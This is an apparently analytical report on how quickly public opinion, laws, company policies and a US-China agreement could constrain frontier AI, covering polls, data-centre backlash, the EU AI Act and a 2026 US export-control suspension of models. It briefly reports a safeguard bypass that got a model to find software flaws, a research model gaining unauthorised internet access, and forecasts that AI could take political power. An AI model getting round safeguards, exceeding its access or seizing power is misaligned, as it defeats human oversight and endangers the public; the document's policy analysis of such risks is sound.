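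But the two companies haven't yet met their target, and others will find the change harder. Some equipment can't accept new software, and the NSA tells operators to identify it and decide how to handle each piece. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. The agency also warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Operators of critical infrastructure may lack the money or staff to replace such equipment quickly. As with SL5, the software changes may be ready soon, while the hardware takes years.

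The new standards may need replacing too. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published research that weakened the mathematics behind two of them. Otto reports that the method poses no practical threat but left Anthropic somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. (The companies later said this work was unrelated to the weaknesses in the older cryptography.) Organisations therefore need systems that let them change the encryption again without rebuilding everything.

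That applies to SL5 data centres too. The draft standard protects the links between sites with two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a fault in one does not expose the data. But if both devices rely on the same mathematics, one discovery could defeat both. Companies choosing this equipment now could reduce the risk by using different mathematics in each device and making sure they can update both.

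## How fast public opinion can change

The US government didn't need public support to order its agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which few Americans had heard of. Limits on frontier AI would cost companies far more and would conflict with the government's wish to lead the world in AI, so elected leaders would probably need public support for them. How long that support takes to build depends on whether voters only have to agree with the limits or also have to care about the issue.

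### Agreement, salience and mobilisation

Agreement means people tell pollsters that AI is risky or that the government should do more about it. Salience means they rank AI among their main concerns. Mobilisation means they vote, protest or organise because of it.

Most Americans already want more AI regulation. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 68% of adults, including 58% of Republicans, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. But a politician loses little by ignoring a majority that votes on other issues, while a much smaller group is harder to ignore if it is mobilised. If 2% of voters switch from one candidate to the other over a single issue, the margin changes by four points, enough to decide a close race.

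Political scientists disagree about whether mass opinion affects policy at all. The Bristol AI Safety Centre summarised the dispute in a 2023 forecast. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy issues and found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on outcomes after controlling for those of economic elites and business groups. Critics, including Peter Enns and Omar Bashir, reanalysed the evidence and found that policy largely followed the middle class when the middle class and elites disagreed, and that proposals strongly supported by either group passed at about the same rate.

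The dispute matters less for AI than it seems to. Gilens and Page measured which policies people preferred, and most voters had probably never thought about many of the 1,779 issues. Average citizens could have little influence over a typical policy but a lot of influence over the few that might decide an election. If so, public agreement alone achieves little, and campaigners need to make voters care about the issue or mobilise them.

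### How quickly opinion has moved before

Opinions about policy usually change slowly. Page and another political scientist, Robert Shapiro, examined more than a thousand questions that pollsters had repeated over about fifty years, and answers to more than half showed no significant change. Even famous shifts took a long time. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 53% in 2011, or less than two points a year.

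An issue's salience can change much faster. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the share of Americans who named an economic problem as the country's most important rose from 31% in December 2007 to 86% in February 2009, as the financial crisis spread. Salience can also fade quickly. According to *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026), the share naming immigration fell from 19% in December 2025 to 10% in January, then rose to 20% in February.

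The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s shows how fast people can mobilise. In 1980, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. That November, voters backed a freeze in most of the states that had it on the ballot, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour.

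Even so, the Senate rejected the freeze, and President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984. The freeze campaigners also had an advantage that AI campaigners lack, because people had known since 1945 what a nuclear weapon could do. A movement against frontier AI that started in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would win a non-binding vote in late 2029, two years after the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher.

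### What Americans have told pollsters about AI

Gallup (2026) measures the salience of issues with the open question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In every month from April to September 2026, at most 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology.

When the AI Futures Project graded the predictions in *AI 2027* in August 2026, it said its biggest error was overestimating how salient AI would be to the public. It also wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey, since it seemed to the group that AI had become much more salient over the past year. A reader objected that AI forecasters mostly meet people who are unusually interested in AI, so their impressions come from a biased sample. The group agreed that anyone with no other evidence should trust the survey over the group's impressions, but suggested looking at other signs,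 such as how many members of Congress talk about catastrophic risks from AI.

When pollsters ask an open question, people answer with whatever comes to mind first, and somebody who fears losing a job to AI may say "jobs". AI ranks higher when pollsters offer a list of issues. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other.

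Repeated questions show that some opinions have moved far more than others. The table below combines the Gallup and Annenberg results with four other sources. Gallup (2026) measured trust in businesses, and Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, reported a poll on AI's environmental impact. National opposition to data centres comes from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). The figures on good and harm are Gallup's, as quoted by a prediction market in *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*

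| Share of Americans who | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Name computers or technology as the most important problem | About 0.4% (2024) | 1% or less (April–September 2026) |
| Say AI does more good than harm | 10% (2023), 13% (2024) | 12% (2025) |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Expect AI's impact on the country over ten years to be somewhat or very negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
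| Are "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact | 41% (2025) | 53% (2026) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Oppose building data centres across the country (voters only) | 14% (March 2025) | 53% (April 2026) |

Opinions of AI itself have moved by a few points a year, in no consistent direction. A longer series also suggests slow change. In Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts*, people chose between two statements about AI's benefits and risks. The share choosing the initially less popular statement rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, overtaking the other.

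Data centres have quickly become less popular. A pollster quoted in Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* called the backlash the fastest development in his 15 years of polling in Wisconsin.

Measured opposition depends on how pollsters ask the question. In March 2026, Annenberg found 49% opposed to a local data centre, while Gallup found about 70%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed one, which probably explains much of the gap. The 12-point rise in Annenberg's series is more reliable than either poll's figure for the level of opposition.

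### The November 2026 elections

Voters acted on this opposition in November 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, and that large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed having one in their community. Most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too.

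Residents of Festus, a Missouri city of 12,000 people, had already mobilised against a $6 billion data centre by informing voters, driving neighbours to the polls and working at polling places during the August primaries. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* reports that a county candidate who criticised how officials had communicated about the project beat several rivals who had taken no public position on it.

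AI was a newly prominent issue in 2026, but still not the main one for most people. AI policy had played no part in the 2024 presidential election, according to *The Coming AI Backlash* (McGuire). In 2026, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), and economic concerns topped NBC's exit polls (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

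Politicians had changed course before election day. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promoted his state in 2025 as a global centre for Google's AI data centres, then paused their construction in 2026. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also turned against "irresponsible" projects. By October, public opposition had stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects, according to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026).

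In March 2025, 65% of voters supported building data centres across the country. Well under two years later, opinion had reversed, people had organised, and New York and Texas had stopped issuing permits for large data centres. This is hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary citizens have no influence, although local construction is unusually easy for them to influence.

### From data centres to frontier AI

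The Annenberg results suggest that many people oppose data centres without wanting any limit on the models trained there. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, but neither expectations about AI's impact nor demand for regulation changed significantly. If people opposed data centres because they feared advanced AI, both should have changed too.

Annenberg also found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of frequent users. But 60% of frequent users opposed a local data centre, almost as many as the 64% of non-users, so the two opinions evidently have different causes.

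Change Research tested this more directly by describing data centres to some voters as facilities for technologies such as AI, and to others without mentioning AI. National opposition was 55% among voters who saw the description with AI and 51% among the rest. AI therefore accounts for little of the opposition, unless most voters already knew that data centres were used for AI.

The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) argues that many Americans worry more about what a data centre would do to their community than about their electricity bills. A company could address the community concerns by building somewhere remote, and still train the same models.

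Worries about jobs and children are more directly about AI. Half of the respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll feared that someone in their household could lose a job to AI, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. In the Annenberg survey, people expected AI to do the most harm to privacy, children's safety online and employment. But these worries lead most naturally to privacy laws, age limits and help for displaced workers. A government could adopt all of those and still leave companies free to automate AI research.

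Many voters also want their country to lead in AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the world leader. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72% rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more out of 10. A voter can want both more regulation and American leadership, but a proposal to slow frontier AI would force a choice between them, at least until other countries agreed to slow down too.

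Opposition to data centres probably carries over to other AI issues more strongly among politicians than it does in the polls. Legislators who have won votes by opposing AI companies over data centres now know that this is politically safe, and may be more willing to oppose them on other issues. Parents, workers and people living near data centres could form an alliance behind a broad AI bill, each for their own reasons, but no one has yet tested whether it would hold together over limits on frontier AI.

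### Whether 2026 brought a risk awareness moment

Oliver Guest, a researcher on AI governance, introduced the term "risk awareness moment" for the point campaigners hope to reach, when the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures against those risks are possible, though not guaranteed. The relevant people may be the general public or policy elites, such as senior officials, legislators and their advisers. Extreme measures are ones that politicians previously considered unthinkable or that impose a very heavy burden.

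In 2023, the Bristol AI Safety Centre put the chance of such a moment among policy elites by 2026 at 60%, with a range of 48% to 72%. It also gave a 44% chance that one was already under way in the United States. The 60% seems to be for the case where it was not, so the two figures together imply:

0.44 + 0.56 × 0.60 ≈ 78%

The forecast named several possible signs. Senior legislators would receive direct advice about extinction risks and have a vivid sense of how these could happen. Serious incidents would show that AI systems could deceive or harm people. AI capabilities would advance sharply, and more influential figures would call for urgent measures such as a moratorium.

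AI capabilities have advanced sharply, and calls for a pause or slowdown have multiplied. The other signs are less clear. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update argued that governments and AI company staff had taken seriously a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while most of the public had not heard of it or had dismissed it as hype. If that is right, opinion has shifted more among elites than among the public.

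But the most powerful part of the American policy elite still wants to go faster. President Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", according to the Pew Research Center. Security researchers at the University of Virginia, who closely follow opinion on data centres, treat public opposition as a threat to national security because it could make the country lose its lead.

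The state pauses on data centres meet half of Guest's definition of a risk awareness moment. They are burdensome, and few people would have thought them possible in early 2025, when most voters supported construction, but concern about extreme risks did not produce them. The general public has fairly clearly not had a risk awareness moment, since only about 1% consider technology the most important problem. Policy elites probably haven't had one either, though this is less certain. The definition concerns what has become possible, so leaders' inaction so far does not rule out such a moment. A single failed forecast at 60%, or even 78%, is weak evidence about the forecaster's skill.

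Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States. The Bristol AI Safety Centre found very little polling on AI risk in China. In one 2021 survey there, 56% of respondents called AI beneficial and 13% called it harmful. Based mainly on speeches and regulations, the Centre gave slightly better than even odds that Chinese policy elites were already having a risk awareness moment in 2023. An international agreement depends on opinion in both the United States and China, and Guest expected one to take about four years to negotiate after a risk awareness moment.

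### Can AI progress do the persuading?

McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, because AI will disrupt the economy, society and national security sooner than most people think. On this view, campaigners do not need decades to change minds, because the public will become alarmed earlier if advanced AI arrives earlier.

The record of 2025 does not support this so far. The 421 people whose forecasts Epoch AI analysed expected that by the end of the year 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The result was about 0.6%. They had also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and it reached $30.4 billion. AI spread much faster than they expected, and public concern rose much less. Wider use may even reassure people, since the Annenberg survey found frequent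 users less negative after allowing for age, party, education and several other differences. (It is also possible that people who already liked AI used it more.)

The reaction against data centres suggests that people respond quickly to changes they can see and dislike. The automation of AI research may be hard to see, because it happens inside companies that keep their strongest models to themselves. In the AI Futures Project's simple model of coding uplift, most of the speed-up comes in the last few months before the Automated Coder arrives. If the public notices only then, even an equally fast reaction would come too late to affect that milestone, though it might still affect what happens afterwards if takeoff is slow.

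McGuire's own date has the same problem. A president elected in November 2028 takes office in January 2029, at least a year after the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. If broader automation arrives in 2050, the expert panel's median date, two decades would remain. Forecasters are also less sure than McGuire that attention will rise so far. In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, the estimate for January 2028 was 11.7% at one point and 19.3% at another. Either would be more than ten times the current level, but well below what the economy reached in 2009.

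Public opinion is therefore a bottleneck, but persuading more people that AI is risky would do little to remove it, because most already want more regulation. Before the evidence is obvious, campaigners need to get some of those people to care about limits on frontier AI as much as people care about a data centre next door. Warnings that name a year may get attention faster, but campaigners lose credibility if the year passes without the event they predicted.

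How soon opinion affects policy also depends on the powers the government already has. New York and Texas could act quickly on data centres because large construction projects need permits, which officials could stop issuing. Companies generally don't need a permit to train a model.

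## Laws and institutions under a shortened schedule

Before a government can refuse a company permission to train a frontier model, it needs a law that allows it to, people who can judge the application, and money to pay them. Most of these have to be put in place one after another, so a new institution takes a long time to set up even when everyone wants it.

### From the mandate to the first fine

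How long each step takes varies a great deal, but recent cases give a rough idea.

| Step | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | EU AI Act, from proposal to adoption | 3 years 2 months |
| Mandate | US executive order on frontier AI, from the announcement of the model that prompted it | About 2 months |
| Budget | US clearinghouse for software flaws, from its deadline to the next budget the Treasury could request | 15 months |
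| Hiring and clearances | US federal employee who needs a top-secret clearance | Roughly a year |
| Technical capacity | UK AI Safety Institute, from first funding to published tests of models | 13 months |
| Legal powers | EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, from the act's entry into force | 2 years |
| First enforcement | EU law on online platforms, from the first formal case to the first fine | 2 years |

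The American mandate came quickly because a president can sign an order alone, but an order can only direct agencies to use the powers and money they already have. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the June 2026 order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, yet the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for the 2027 financial year. Unless Congress adds money or the Treasury takes it from other work, dedicated funding will start in October 2027 at the earliest.

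Some steps can overlap, since an agency can hire staff and develop tests while it waits for its powers to begin. But it can't enforce a law before it exists, and in the European examples the mandate, the wait for powers and the first enforcement add up to just over seven years. Companies usually start complying before anyone is fined, so a law has some effect sooner.

### The EU AI Act's schedule

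The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. They adopted the act in June 2024, and it entered into force that August, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Its duties began in stages, and those for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

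The duties did not start then. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. If the new dates hold, companies will have to comply six and a half to seven and a half years after the Commission first proposed the duties.

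One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Engineers learn little from a legal duty to manage risks until a standard specifies what counts as managing them, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the duties began. Companies needed the standards in order to comply, so fixing a date in law did nothing to bring compliance forward. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) makes clear that legislators also wanted to reduce the burden on business, so the delay was partly a response to political pressure. The EU took eight months to relax its deadlines, compared with more than three years to pass the act.

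The same amendment added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These start on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment took effect, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Banning a specific product takes far less preparation than requiring every company to run its systems well. A legislature with little time could therefore start with prohibitions, provided it can describe what it wants to prohibit.

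The delay barely affected the rules for frontier models. ComplexDiscovery reported in the summer that the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models, was still on track to take up its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. The amendment expanded that role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This part of the act kept to its schedule, but the schedule was five years and three months long. If the US Congress took up a similar law in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, the US regulator would have its powers in April 2032. That is more than four years after the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, and 18 years before the expert panel's median date for much broader automation.

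### Two institutes built in about a year

In 2023, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes without legislation, which was much faster. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on frontier models in April and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The US Commerce Department announced its own institute the same month. Each published tests of frontier models about a year after it began. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

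The two institutes saved time by skipping the slowest step, but neither could block a release or make a company hand over a model. Even so, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American institute test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined later. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements didn't cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

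The institutes also outlasted the policy around them. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. CAISI survived with a new name and new priorities. Some tasks in Trump's own order of June 2026 are similar to ones in the order he had rescinded, so agencies probably had to restart work that they could have been finishing.

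### June 2026 in the United States

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

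The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. It could hardly have created one anyway, because mandatory licensing would need authorisation from an existing law or a new one from Congress, as Just Security explained.

Ten days later, the government used an existing law to take two models off the market. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular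 frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes training a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a limited number of trusted users use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

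By then OpenAI had changed its plans too. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The government approved the broad launch on 8 July. In less than four weeks, without a new law, the government had gained a say over when the strongest American models reach the public.

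It is much harder to tell whether the government used that power well. Anthropic says it tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a widely used product over something that older models could already do. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the government's letter to the company contained no details of the concern, so outsiders have mostly Anthropic's account.

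### What the improvised system lacks

Part of the problem is that nobody had agreed on when a government should act, and there was no common standard for judging how serious a method of bypassing safeguards is. After the directive, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal would score each method by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Officials could have used something like this on 12 June, and the first version took only weeks to write.

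The government's own criteria remain secret. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves classified, since publishing a hacking test would help hackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their models.

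A developer that disagrees with a decision has few ways to challenge it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order gives the government no deadline for responding and doesn't define the models it covers. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner thinks a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Otherwise, he argues, a president could secretly hold back one company's model and approve a rival's. The worry is plausible because the administration had been in a separate legal fight with Anthropic since February.

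The James Madison Institute draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. It thinks any point of control, however well designed, will eventually become a political tool, so it would rather have companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Most of this arrangement already exists, so it could be set up quickly. But it would fail in the case that matters most for a transition plan, when a company thinks it can't wait. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

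Staffing may be the hardest gap to close quickly. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said that because officials dismissed the risks, they did "no preparatory work" and did not hire the experts that reviews require, PYMNTS reports. The government already has some expertise, but much of the technical knowledge is in the defence and homeland security departments, which have only consulting roles in the new clearinghouse that the Treasury leads, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

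The powers used in June also miss much of what a transition plan needs to control. They mainly restrict who may use a finished model, and the framework covers models that are good at hacking. A company could automate its own AI research with a model it never releases. An export directive might still disrupt that work by locking out foreign employees, as it did at Anthropic, but that is a crude way to slow research.

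### Anthropic's pause commitment

Companies have built institutions of their own. Since September 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The first version defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such company policies as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

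Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

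The argument about the least careful developers was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. The difference was that the industry-wide agreement on risks Anthropic had hoped for hadn't come. The pledge had in effect relied on other institutions catching up, and after 29 months they had not. The EU took 38 months just to adopt its act. The rule clearly gave way under time pressure, although the pressure came from competitors and slow legislators rather than from a new forecast. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

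Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies more on disclosure, with published risk reports and rules for outside review. It also changes much more often. Its changelog lists four versions in the 29 months before February 2026 and five between then and early July. A company that can rewrite its rules every few weeks can keep up with the technology, which no legislature can do, but nobody else can plan around rules that may be dropped within a month.

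On 10 November, soon after the policy was revised, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The original policy would have required a company in that position to stop if its protections weren't ready, whereas the revised policy required it to report.

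### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its training. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also reviews each model before its own staff may use it, which covers some of the internal use that the government's framework leaves out.

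OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September is the best example of a company's safety process working while AI was advancing quickly. It also seems to contradict the view, which Semafor attributes to the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that no company can slow down by itself. But the pause set OpenAI back only a little, since eleven days is roughly a tenth of the doubling time METR has measured for recent models, about three and a half months. OpenAI also had a specific fault to repair, so it could expect to start again soon. Anthropic gave up a commitment to wait for protections that might take years to develop, and no company has yet shown that it would wait for such protections while its rivals kept going.

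### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

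Through this access, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI research was speeding up. METR published its assessment on 5 November, five days before Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish and is there at Anthropic's invitation. The British and American institutes needed about a year to learn how to test frontier models. If Congress created a regulator in 2027, these evaluators could save it much of that time, but the regulator would still have to wait for its legal powers.

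## Negotiating and verifying an international agreement in time

A national regulator can stop only companies in its own country. To limit AI development in both leading countries, the United States and China would have to negotiate an agreement and then find ways to check that both were keeping it.

### Guest's study of negotiating times

In 2023, Oliver Guest made the most detailed estimate of how long this would take. He studied a possible agreement that would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with the wrong goals. Officials would judge the danger by proxies, such as how much computing power a run needs or whether it uses reinforcement learning. Inspectors and special features on AI chips would check compliance, and members would stop selling AI chips to countries that hadn't joined.

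Guest started from five groups of past agreements and gave each group a weight.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia on strategic nuclear arms | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
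| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the safeguards taking effect |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is:

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years

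The safeguards group has a fifth of the weight but contributes 1.9 years of the 4.5-year average. Without it, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100%, the average is about 3.3 years. One could reasonably leave it out, because countries made these agreements with the IAEA and not with a rival, and Guest counted the time until they took effect instead of until signature. But it is the only group made up entirely of agreements to let inspectors in, which may well be the hardest part of an AI agreement.

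The groups also overlap. For example, SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, is in both nuclear weapons groups. The average therefore depends on fewer independent cases than it seems to.

Guest then used his judgement to adjust the average. He expected leaders who feared a catastrophe to move faster than past negotiators, and he thought AI might help them find compromises. But AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and countries seem to have made fewer agreements since the Cold War. His final estimate was that an agreement would be signed four years after a risk awareness moment, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. A risk awareness moment is when concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures politically possible.

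The four-year estimate applies only if the talks succeed. Guest gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously enough to reach an agreement eventually. Even for that, he assumed that the public and policy elites in both countries would have risk awareness moments and that there would be a determined campaign for the agreement. If four years is his median, the chance of a signed agreement within four years of those moments is about 20%.

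Countries can agree faster when they ask less of each other. The Council of Europe's convention on AI took about two years, from the drafting committee's first meeting in April 2022 to adoption in May 2024. The United States and Japan joined the negotiations, but China did not. The convention commits its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It exempts national security activities and doesn't limit the training of AI systems. Guest had doubted that other countries could lead the United States and China into an agreement on training runs. His reasons were that nobody could make those two join, and that they could negotiate such an agreement themselves if they wanted one.

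### Whether there would be enough time

Guest left open whether an agreement would come in time to be useful. Later in 2023, the Bristol AI Safety Centre estimated at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time. Its author would have guessed that negotiations take only one or two years, but deferred to Guest's more extensive research. He or she allowed another 6 to 12 months after signing for oversight to start working, though preparation might cut this to between one and three months.

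The Centre considered three ways in which an agreement could come too late:

- AI might become so efficient that controlling chips no longer controlled AI. The Centre gave this a 20–40% chance of happening around the time transformative AI arrived.
- AI might take political power and leave people unable to regulate it. The Centre thought this more than 80% likely within a year of transformative AI.
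- People might become so dependent on AI that they could no longer restrict it. The Centre gave this a 60–80% chance, and thought it could happen about two years before transformative AI.

These percentages are mostly intuition. But if the Centre is right about dependence, the agreement has to be working two years before the date most forecasts give.

The 40% estimate also depended on a risk awareness moment either already happening in 2023 or being likely by 2026. By the Centre's figures, a moment in 2023 would have led to a working agreement by about 2028. Such a moment probably still hasn't come, so at least three of those five years have been lost. Anyone whose AI timelines haven't lengthened since 2023 should now put the chance below 40%.

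### A calendar that starts in 2027

Suppose both countries have a risk awareness moment on 1 January 2027, and inspections start working 6 to 12 months after they sign.

| Time to signature | Signed | Inspections working |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (low end of Guest's range) | Start of 2029 | Mid-2029 to start of 2030 |
| 3.3 years (past average without nuclear safeguards) | Spring 2030 | Late 2030 to spring 2031 |
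| 4 years (Guest's estimate) | Start of 2031 | Mid-2031 to start of 2032 |
| 4.5 years (past average) | Mid-2031 | Start to middle of 2032 |
| 8 years (high end of Guest's range) | Start of 2035 | Mid-2035 to start of 2036 |

All these dates are later than 2027, when the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, and at least 14 years before 2050, the expert panel's median for much broader automation. Whether to include the nuclear safeguards group therefore matters mainly to people who expect the decisive milestone in the early 2030s.

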